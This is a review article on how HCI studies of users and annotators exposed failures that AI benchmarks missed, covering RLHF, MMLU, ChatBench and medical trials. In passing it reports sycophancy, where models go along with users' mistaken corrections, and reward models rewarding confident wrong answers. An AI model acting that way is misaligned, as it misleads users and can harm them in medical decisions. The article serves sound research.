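# Human-computer interaction research and AI alignment since 2022: what studies of users and annotators showed that benchmarks missed

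## How language models were tested and how users were studied up to 2022

Human-computer interaction (HCI) research studies how people use computer systems, mostly by observing them and running experiments. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, or what is good for them. Until about 2022 the two fields had little to do with each other. HCI researchers measured what people did with an interface, while alignment researchers mostly measured a model's output. After chat assistants spread in late 2022, both began studying conversations between people and language models, and they found failures that researchers had missed when testing the model alone. Some occurred when users accepted wrong answers that sounded right. Others began earlier, with the paid annotators whose judgments were used to train the models.

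### Language models, chat assistants and benchmarks

A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. In its raw state, it predicts how a document would continue, which may not answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a raw model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Chat assistants are language models like Tülu 3, trained and packaged for conversation.

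A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which a tester runs on a model with no user present. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard one, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, many from practice exams, in 57 subjects. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. The tester shows the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new one. The model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability, and its score is the share of correct answers. Guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowdworkers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, which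 was partly an educated guess.

Benchmark designers chose lettered answers over free text because free text is hard to grade and nobody had a standard way to do it. The format is still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on right-or-wrong records of 4,272 models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. But the format leaves out most of what happens when people use a model, such as wording a question badly, misreading a reply, or having to decide whether to believe it.

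### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Around 2022, the main technique for turning a raw model into an assistant was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a family of models that came before ChatGPT.

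1. Contractors write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developers train GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors rank several of the model's replies from best to worst. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. The assistant replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each reply, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its scores rise.

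The reward model gives a number $r(x,y)$ to a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. It turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator would prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored reply a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each contractor ranked four to nine replies at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Only the gaps matter, so a high score just means that people like these contractors would tend to pick that reply over the others. In the third step, the developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from the model of step one. Without a penalty like this,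 an assistant can learn to give replies that score well for bad reasons.

People take part in this process at fewer points than its name suggests. About 40 paid contractors wrote the demonstrations and did the ranking, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts but played no further part. In the third step, the reward model rated replies in place of the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, without seeing where the reply would be used. They also noted that the customer might be a business whose interests differ from those of its users, such as a company that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. They claimed to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers rather than to human values. Those labelers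 agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Outsiders could seldom check the reward models that carried those preferences. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that developers had rarely released these models or evaluated them rigorously, though they scrutinized the finished assistants heavily.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic put annotators in a position closer to that of users. Crowdworkers held their own conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. This was better than having them guess at a stranger's purpose, but it still recorded first impressions. Bai and colleagues told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and found that they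 often preferred replies with dead links. The resulting preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) had a similar weakness. It scored a long, confident and subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work much higher than a bare admission of not knowing. By December of that year, Anthropic was using people for less of the work. In the method described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), people supplied comparisons for helpfulness, and a model supplied the feedback on harm.

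### What alignment researchers measured

Both companies wanted assistants that were helpful, honest and harmless, and they measured each quality in its own way.

OpenAI measured helpfulness by asking contractors which replies they preferred. They chose the replies of the largest InstructGPT over those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT with one hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Because these raters came from the same pool as the contractors who had produced the training data, Ouyang and colleagues also tested new contractors who had produced none, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This check addresses overfitting to particular raters, but it doesn't show whether customers got their jobs done.

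Honesty was harder to measure because researchers could not directly check what a model believes, so they measured truthfulness instead. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.) The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions and the human baseline was 94%, though the baseline was a single participant who answered 250 of them with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned more of people's misconceptions. An answer of "no comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether answers were informative. The best model was both truthful and informative on only 21% of the questions.

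To test for harm, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers "red-team" the model by trying to provoke bad replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery. This worked as a test of refusal. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a preference model trained on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. OpenAI's experience better shows the limits of rating a reply without knowing its reader. Its contractors at first marked whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the reply. They replaced it with questions about things a rater can see on the page, such as sexual or violent content.

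### What HCI brought

HCI researchers were concerned about automation bias before they began studying AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence or one's own judgment contradicts it. In their usual experiment, participants make a series of decisions, some alone and some with advice from an AI system, and the researchers compare accuracy under the two conditions. Because the researchers know which advice was wrong, they can count how often participants followed it.

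In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at the CHI conference in 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such experiments. In all of them, AI advice with an explanation had helped people, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much stronger, participants do best by agreeing with it, so the experiment can't reveal much about their judgment.

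Bansal and colleagues picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law-school entrance test. On the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time, and workers earned a bonus only for accuracy above 90%, so they could not get it by copying the AI. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, against 82% for people alone.

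Explanations produced no significant further gain in accuracy. For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, people took the explanation as a reason to agree with the AI, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For the book reviews, explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. The study probably overstates how well people use AI advice, because participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and someone who asks an assistant for advice at home usually doesn't.

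HCI researchers also interview people to learn why they acted as they did, and study logs of what people typed and clicked to learn what they do when no experimenter has set the task. Bansal and colleagues asked similar questions on a small scale in their closing survey, where participants who judged book reviews reported ignoring the AI more often than the other participants did. Interviews and logs don't come with correct answers to check against, so it is hard to measure from them alone how often people were misled.

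### Where the two fields already overlapped

Some alignment researchers were already running experiments on people, so the contrast between the fields is one of degree. In November 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported an experiment from Anthropic on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They had hired participants answer 100 MMLU questions with an unreliable chat assistant, then 100 without it. A second group did the same with reading questions under a five-minute limit. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues as especially relevant and lays out its results in the same way they did.

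| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | Earlier experiment, in Bansal and colleagues |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| MMLU questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | Bowman and colleagues |
| Timed reading questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | Bowman and colleagues |

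The model-alone figures from Bowman and colleagues are the best they could get by prompting. With a plain prompt, the model scored 57.2% on MMLU, the same as the unaided participants. The results are based on four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth from each group who did very well unaided (84% on MMLU), because the experiment was about people who need help. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where help fails. They also believed that nobody had tested people on MMLU questions before, although Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a score of 34.5% for crowdworkers two years earlier. The gap between 34.5% and 57.2% is a reason to be cautious about any single "human score".

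The transcripts showed two problems that MMLU scores would not have revealed. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently. With the model's help, their confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat higher than their accuracy. The model also readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, and went along with participants' misunderstandings.

Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. A warning that corrects overreliance can cause underreliance.

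Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A sycophantic model may therefore endorse a user's false belief instead of correcting it.

InstructGPT had shown a cruder relative of sycophancy: asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Until then, most HCI experiments on AI advice had used systems that gave a label and a percentage, which participants could accept or reject but not question. Alignment researchers had models that could hold a conversation, but the people talking to them were hired to do so. In *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a survey from the following May, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier work on text generation had concentrated on inputs and outputs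 and overlooked users' preferences and experience. ChatGPT was trained with RLHF, and members of the public used it for their own purposes. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick describe how its spread raised questions about how regular conversation with such models affects people, including their moral judgments. HCI researchers could now run reliance experiments on the same kind of assistant that alignment researchers were training, and within weeks the HALIE study had compared models by how well people worked with them.

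## Tests that compare a model alone with people using it

To find out what a benchmark misses, researchers can give the same questions to a model alone and to people who can ask the model for help. Bowman and colleagues did this with four people per task. A month later, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues did it with hundreds of people in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), which also laid out HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), a general scheme for such tests.

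### States, actions and eight kinds of measure

Lee and colleagues start from the observation that nobody uses a bare model. People use a system, which consists of a model, an interface and some code that turns what the user types into a prompt. A session with that system is a series of states and actions. The state $s_t$ is everything the system holds at step $t$, mainly the text on the screen, such as the chat so far and a half-typed message. The action $a_t$ is what the user does next, such as pressing a key or clicking "send". The system works out the following state from those two:

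$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Transition}(s_t, a_t)$$

After a keystroke, only the text in the box changes. After a click on "send", the code builds a prompt, passes it to the model and displays the reply. The list of pairs, $(s_1,a_1), (s_2,a_2), \dots$, is an interaction trace, which researchers can replay and measure. To use this notation, researchers must write down design choices that can change the results. In HALIE's crossword task, for example, solvers could see the whole chat, but the code sent the model only their latest message, so the model received follow-up questions without their context.

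A benchmark like MMLU measures the quality of an output as judged by a third party (the answer key). Lee and colleagues vary all three parts of that measure. Researchers can measure the process as well as the output, for instance by counting how often a person had to ask the model. They can use the user's view instead of a third party's. They can also measure preference, such as whether the user enjoyed the session, as well as quality. Together these choices give eight combinations, and a benchmark like MMLU covers one.

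The researchers tried the scheme on five tasks: chatting about a social situation, answering MMLU questions, solving crosswords, summarizing text and writing metaphors. Crowdworkers did each task with one of four models, producing 1,015 recorded interactions. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and Davinci, which it had not. The fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

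Which model was best sometimes depended on the measure. People writing metaphors made the fewest edits to TextDavinci's suggestions, but they spent less time and asked for fewer suggestions with Davinci. People chatting rated TextDavinci best on most qualities but were just as willing to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies were more specific to what they had said. When a user mentioned going home for Christmas, TextDavinci typically wished them a safe trip, while Davinci's replies included questions about their plans.

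### Rankings that change when people join in

Lee and colleagues' most direct comparison of models with and without users was on MMLU questions. They recruited 342 workers, who each answered ten questions, half of them with an assistant. On the nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models alone, but people who used it tied for best with people who used TextDavinci. On US foreign policy, Jumbo was the least accurate alone and Davinci the most accurate, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may use an assistant to look up relevant facts, which a model can supply even if it can't pick the right answer itself.

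They also say such reversals were a minority, and the evidence for each one is weak because the pool had only 30 questions, six per subject. A single question moves a model's nutrition score by about 17 percentage points. The reversals show that a ranking can flip but don't establish how often this happens.

The crossword task measured both how helpful people found each model and how well they solved puzzles with it. Each of 350 workers spent half an hour on one of five puzzles with an "AI Teammate". They rated TextDavinci's helpfulness at 3.14 out of 5, against 1.92 to 2.27 for the other models. But people using TextDavinci filled in significantly more correct letters on only one of the five puzzles, and on another they did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models gave fluent, confident misinformation that people mistook for help. TextBabbage, for instance, replied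 that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. Every solver had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the models was better than no assistant.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran the MMLU comparison on a larger scale. They tested GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 crowdworkers each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot. Half of them had to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat, and the other half could open it immediately. Participants earned five dollars plus ten cents per correct answer. The main study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations.

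Alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. People using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by 9 points when they went straight to the chat and by 5 when they first answered by themselves. The table gives accuracy on three of the five sets of questions, and its figures for users cover those who went straight to the chat. The two columns for the model alone show results from different ways of asking it the same question.

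| Questions | Model | Model alone, one letter | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4o | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| High-school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Conceptual physics | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
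| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

People using GPT-4o did worse than the model answering alone in free text on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. Llama made more mistakes for people to catch, and people hardly needed its help on the moral scenarios, where they did better without it (though that difference could be chance). *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports something similar for assistants that search a set of documents before replying. When people used them, a model with 8 billion parameters did as well as one with 70 billion. Results like these might change someone's choice between a large model and a cheap one.

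### How much of the gap comes from the lettered format

Some of the difference between benchmark scores and people's results comes from how the benchmark is run. Scores from the usual version of MMLU, in which the model answers with a single letter, differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. Chang and colleagues then imitated what a lazy but sensible user might do by pasting in the whole question with its options and letting the model answer freely. They used GPT-4o to extract the chosen option from each reply. The average difference fell to 10 points.

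GPT-4o scored 49% on high-school mathematics when it had to answer with one letter, while people using it scored 70%, so the benchmark underestimated the model. About half of that error came from the one-letter format, which left the model no room to work through a calculation. That half can be removed without testing any users, which is a partial defence of benchmarks. Chang and colleagues also point out that HALIE scored its models with the one-letter method, so the format may have contributed to some of HALIE's reversals.

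The rest of the error is harder to remove. Across individual questions, the correlation between free-text scores and the accuracy of people using the model was only about 0.45. Some scatter is inevitable when only a few people answer each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using the model had been as accurate as the model alone. Taking into account how well people did without help raises the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether they had tried the question first.

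The conversations explain some of this. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort them and found that only 34% resembled a benchmark test, with the user typing in the question nearly as written, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer. They had disabled copy and paste because they reasoned that someone with a real question usually has it in their head. That is fair for many uses, but a student with a homework sheet would paste, and the 34% would surely have been higher if the workers could have pasted too.

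One analysis covered more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. So most of these errors arose before the person had a correct answer to accept or reject. People's wording could also help. When a person got a question right that GPT-4o alone almost always got wrong, GPT-4o had given that person the correct answer about half the time.

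### A medical example, step by step

An experiment on medical advice helps show where correct answers are lost. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

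Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. For each, they chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before replying) or a control group, who could use whatever they would use at home. For most of the control group, that was a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as identifying the conditions correctly if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

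| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average for the models alone was 94.9%. In conversation, each model lost between 18 and 32 points because it received only what a participant chose to type instead of the scenario itself. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each model on each scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

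The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct reply and then added wrong suggestions when the participant supplied more detail. In two other conversations, a model's reply focused on a term mentioned only in passing, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended an incomplete American phone number, and the same conversation included the Australian emergency line. In the most alarming pair of transcripts, both about bleeding around the brain, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only one participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important difference.

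The larger loss came afterwards, when roughly half of the participants or more left out of their answer a relevant condition that the model had named. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants named 1.33 conditions each, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some did better, including a participant who steered Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms in a conversation about kidney-stone pain.

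The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants. By that ratio, fewer than half of the control group succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants with a model chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, against 56.3% for the models alone. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the trial, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." His explanation fits the results for naming a condition better than those for choosing a course of action, since the models often chose the wrong action on their own.

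The 94.9% figure also needs some care. One match from the doctors' list was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to score. Bean and colleagues added the model-alone tests after registering their plan for the trial, to help explain its results. Neither point undermines the finding that people with an assistant did no better than people with a search engine, because that comparison doesn't use the model-alone score.

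Ordinary medical benchmarks did not predict these failures. On 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, they scored above 80% on a topic where participants using them scored below 20%. The failures also did not appear when Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients.

### Trials in which assistance helped

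Other medical trials had quite different results. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 students at Marburg University in Germany three written cases of joint and immune disease. Half could use GPT-4o as well as the usual websites, and half had only the websites. The students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone.

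The last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the students' lead over the model amounts to six of the 102 answers in each group (34 students on three cases). On a case of rheumatoid arthritis, consulting GPT-4o lowered the share of students with the right diagnosis from 73.5% to 52.9%, because it usually suggested the juvenile form of the disease. But 85.3% of the students with GPT-4o correctly diagnosed a rarer disease that nobody in the control group recognized.

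Experienced doctors also gained, but they fell well short of the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. Participants included the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5 and 37.2% without. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Those with suggestions had first committed to their own answer. When that answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. When their answer was right and GPT-5's was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases.

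Bentegeac and colleagues also summarize three earlier trials with physicians. Goh and colleagues found that doctors with a language model scored 2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored higher than both groups, and 16 points higher than the one with conventional resources. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors used the model in two structured ways and did better with either than without it, but no better than the model alone. Qazi and colleagues found a large gain among physicians in a lower-middle-income country who had taken a course on how to use AI.

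| People | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming a condition | under 50% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | Bean and colleagues |
| Medical students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | Roemer and colleagues |
| Mostly kidney specialists | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Bentegeac and colleagues |
| Physicians, two ways of working with the model | 75% | 85% and 82% | 90% | Everett and colleagues, in Bentegeac and colleagues |
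| Physicians after a course on AI | 42.6% | 71.4% | – | Qazi and colleagues, in Bentegeac and colleagues |

### What separates the cases

Expertise doesn't explain the differences between the trials well. Students gained 45 points, while the doctors in Goh's trial gained almost nothing. Among the nephrology participants, Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit by specialty or years of experience, though they warn that the trial was too small to rule one out. Medical training probably did give the students one advantage over members of the public. Two students doubted GPT-4o's suggestion of juvenile arthritis, asked it about the age limit for that diagnosis, and kept their own correct answer.

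How good people are compared with the model matters more. ChatBench's users often did better than Llama alone but seldom better than GPT-4o alone, which fits the gains Bansal and colleagues found on items where people and the model were evenly matched. Roemer and colleagues say that experiments have rarely shown people with a model beating both the model alone and people alone, citing a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Their own result is an exception, since the students started far behind GPT-4o but did slightly better than it when they used it.

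The Oxford trial differed most from the other two in how the case reached the model. At Marburg, the researchers gave students a standard prompt and told them to enter the complete case, and staff made them repeat the step if they left anything out. The nephrology participants did not have to describe anything, because they saw suggestions that GPT-5 had already produced. Neither design could lose information through a user's incomplete description, so both tested only whether the user takes up a good suggestion. The kidney specialists did about as well at this as the Oxford participants. They corrected 48% of the answers that GPT-5 could have put right, and when the model suggested a relevant condition to the Oxford participants, they reported it at most about half the time. The two measures aren't the same, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the public's particular difficulty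 was describing the case.

The size of the gain also depends on what the control group could use. The nephrology control group had nothing to consult, which makes the assistant look better than it would against a textbook or a search engine. The Oxford control group had the NHS website, which is hard to improve on for common illnesses. These resources can't fully explain the differences in gain, because the Marburg control group had search engines and a medical reference site and still got only a third of the cases right.

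The interface can change results even when the model stays the same. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults hold health conversations in the Google Health app. Some talked to a plain chatbot and others to an agent, built on the same model, that followed a set procedure of collecting medical background, explaining what to expect from the appointment and drawing up a list of questions for the doctor. Clinicians who did not know which system they were rating scored the agent significantly higher, as did the users. This was Google's test of its own product, and it measured the quality of the conversations, not whether anyone reached a correct diagnosis. The clinicians' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the users', which is the divergence between third-party and first-person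 measures that HALIE had warned about.

A stronger model helps most when people use its answers. The Marburg students did best on the case that GPT-4o handled well and worst on the one it handled badly. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition when tested alone, but this did not help the people who used it.

### Role play, paid participants and older models

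All of the diagnostic trials in the table used written cases, and the Oxford participants were not ill. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone in pain can say where it hurts without rereading a page and has a strong reason to get the answer right, but a written case also lists facts that a frightened patient might not notice or remember. Bean and colleagues accept that their design leaves out urgency and stress. They used written scenarios to keep participants safe, and they recommend more realistic tests only once assistants succeed in these. Evidence from actual care is scarcer. Roemer and colleagues cite a large study of primary care in Kenya in which clinicians using AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but it did not test patients looking after themselves.

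Crowdworkers might also not try very hard. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 each. But low effort should also have hurt the control group, which came from the same pool, unless chatting with an assistant takes more effort than searching the web. Chang and colleagues ran one pilot with ten-cent bonuses for correct answers and one without, and the bonuses raised accuracy by about 3 points. Ten cents is a small incentive, but the unpaid volunteers in the nephrology trial, who were professionals working on their own subject, still ignored half of the suggestions that would have corrected them.

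The objection about old models is stronger. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI and others have released far better models since. They describe their results as a lower bound on what assistants could do. A newer model might well recover some of the symptoms that participants left out by asking about them, as a doctor would. The study by Tan and colleagues, published in October 2026, suggests that conversations go better when the assistant asks such questions. But every participant had an assistant, so the study can't show whether people end up better off than with a search engine.

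Better models have not closed the gap for professionals. GPT-5 came out a year after the Oxford data collection began, and doctors using it still scored 20 points below the model alone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, includes a randomized study of physicians with a GPT-5.4 assistant. The assistant improved their scores modestly, but they still scored below the best models alone. When they did use the assistant, they exchanged 1.8 messages with it on average, and many of its good recommendations never reached their final plans. They would have outscored the assistant if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans.

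## Experiments on when people accept wrong answers

People lose points by ignoring good advice, as those physicians did, and by taking bad advice, as some of the Marburg students did. A single accuracy score combines the two kinds of loss. Researchers who study reliance separate them by recording whether each of the model's answers was right and whether the user accepted it.

### A formula for reliance

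Take a question with two possible answers and a model that gives one of them. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $R_c$ the share of its correct answers that the user accepts, and $R_w$ the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The user's accuracy is therefore

$$A = p\,R_c + (1-p)(1-R_w)$$

In an invented example, a model is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The user decides correctly 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. The developers then add a warning that the model makes mistakes, and the user accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The user's accuracy is now 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is still 78%. The warning cut overreliance by 20 points, but accuracy didn't improve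 because the user also accepted 5 points fewer of the right answers, which are four times as common as wrong ones.

A change that lowers $R_w$ by $b$ and $R_c$ by $a$ raises the user's accuracy only if $b/a$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. That threshold is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The warning in the example would raise the user's accuracy from 60% to 67.5% with the 50% model, but lower it from 87% to about 83% with the 95% model. So a design that helps users can start to hurt them when the model becomes more accurate.

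As $p$ rises, overall accuracy also becomes a weaker measure of overreliance. With a model that is right 99% of the time, a user who accepts every mistake scores only one percentage point lower than a user who catches them all. To measure $R_w$, researchers have to plant errors much more often than a good assistant would make them.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which features of a reply change the two acceptance rates. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, chosen from those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (the correct answer is no). Each question came with a prepared reply from an invented assistant called Theta, whose replies were correct on four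 of the eight. Half of the replies included an explanation and half included three clickable links, in every combination. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
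| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

The last column applies the formula to a better model, assuming people would accept its answers at the same rates.

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation to the links undid most of that reduction. In the experiment, people did best with links alone. If Theta had been right 80% of the time, they would have done best with both, and explanations alone would have slightly beaten links alone. At that accuracy, people in every condition would also have done much worse than someone who simply agreed with Theta each time. This is partly because the experiment used questions that people tend to get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers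 often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

Explanations also made people less likely to have further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. When it included an explanation, 27.6% did, and participants were more confident in their answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap could be due to more careful people opening links. Most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, although the linked pages tended to be accurate and relevant.

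Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One reply said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

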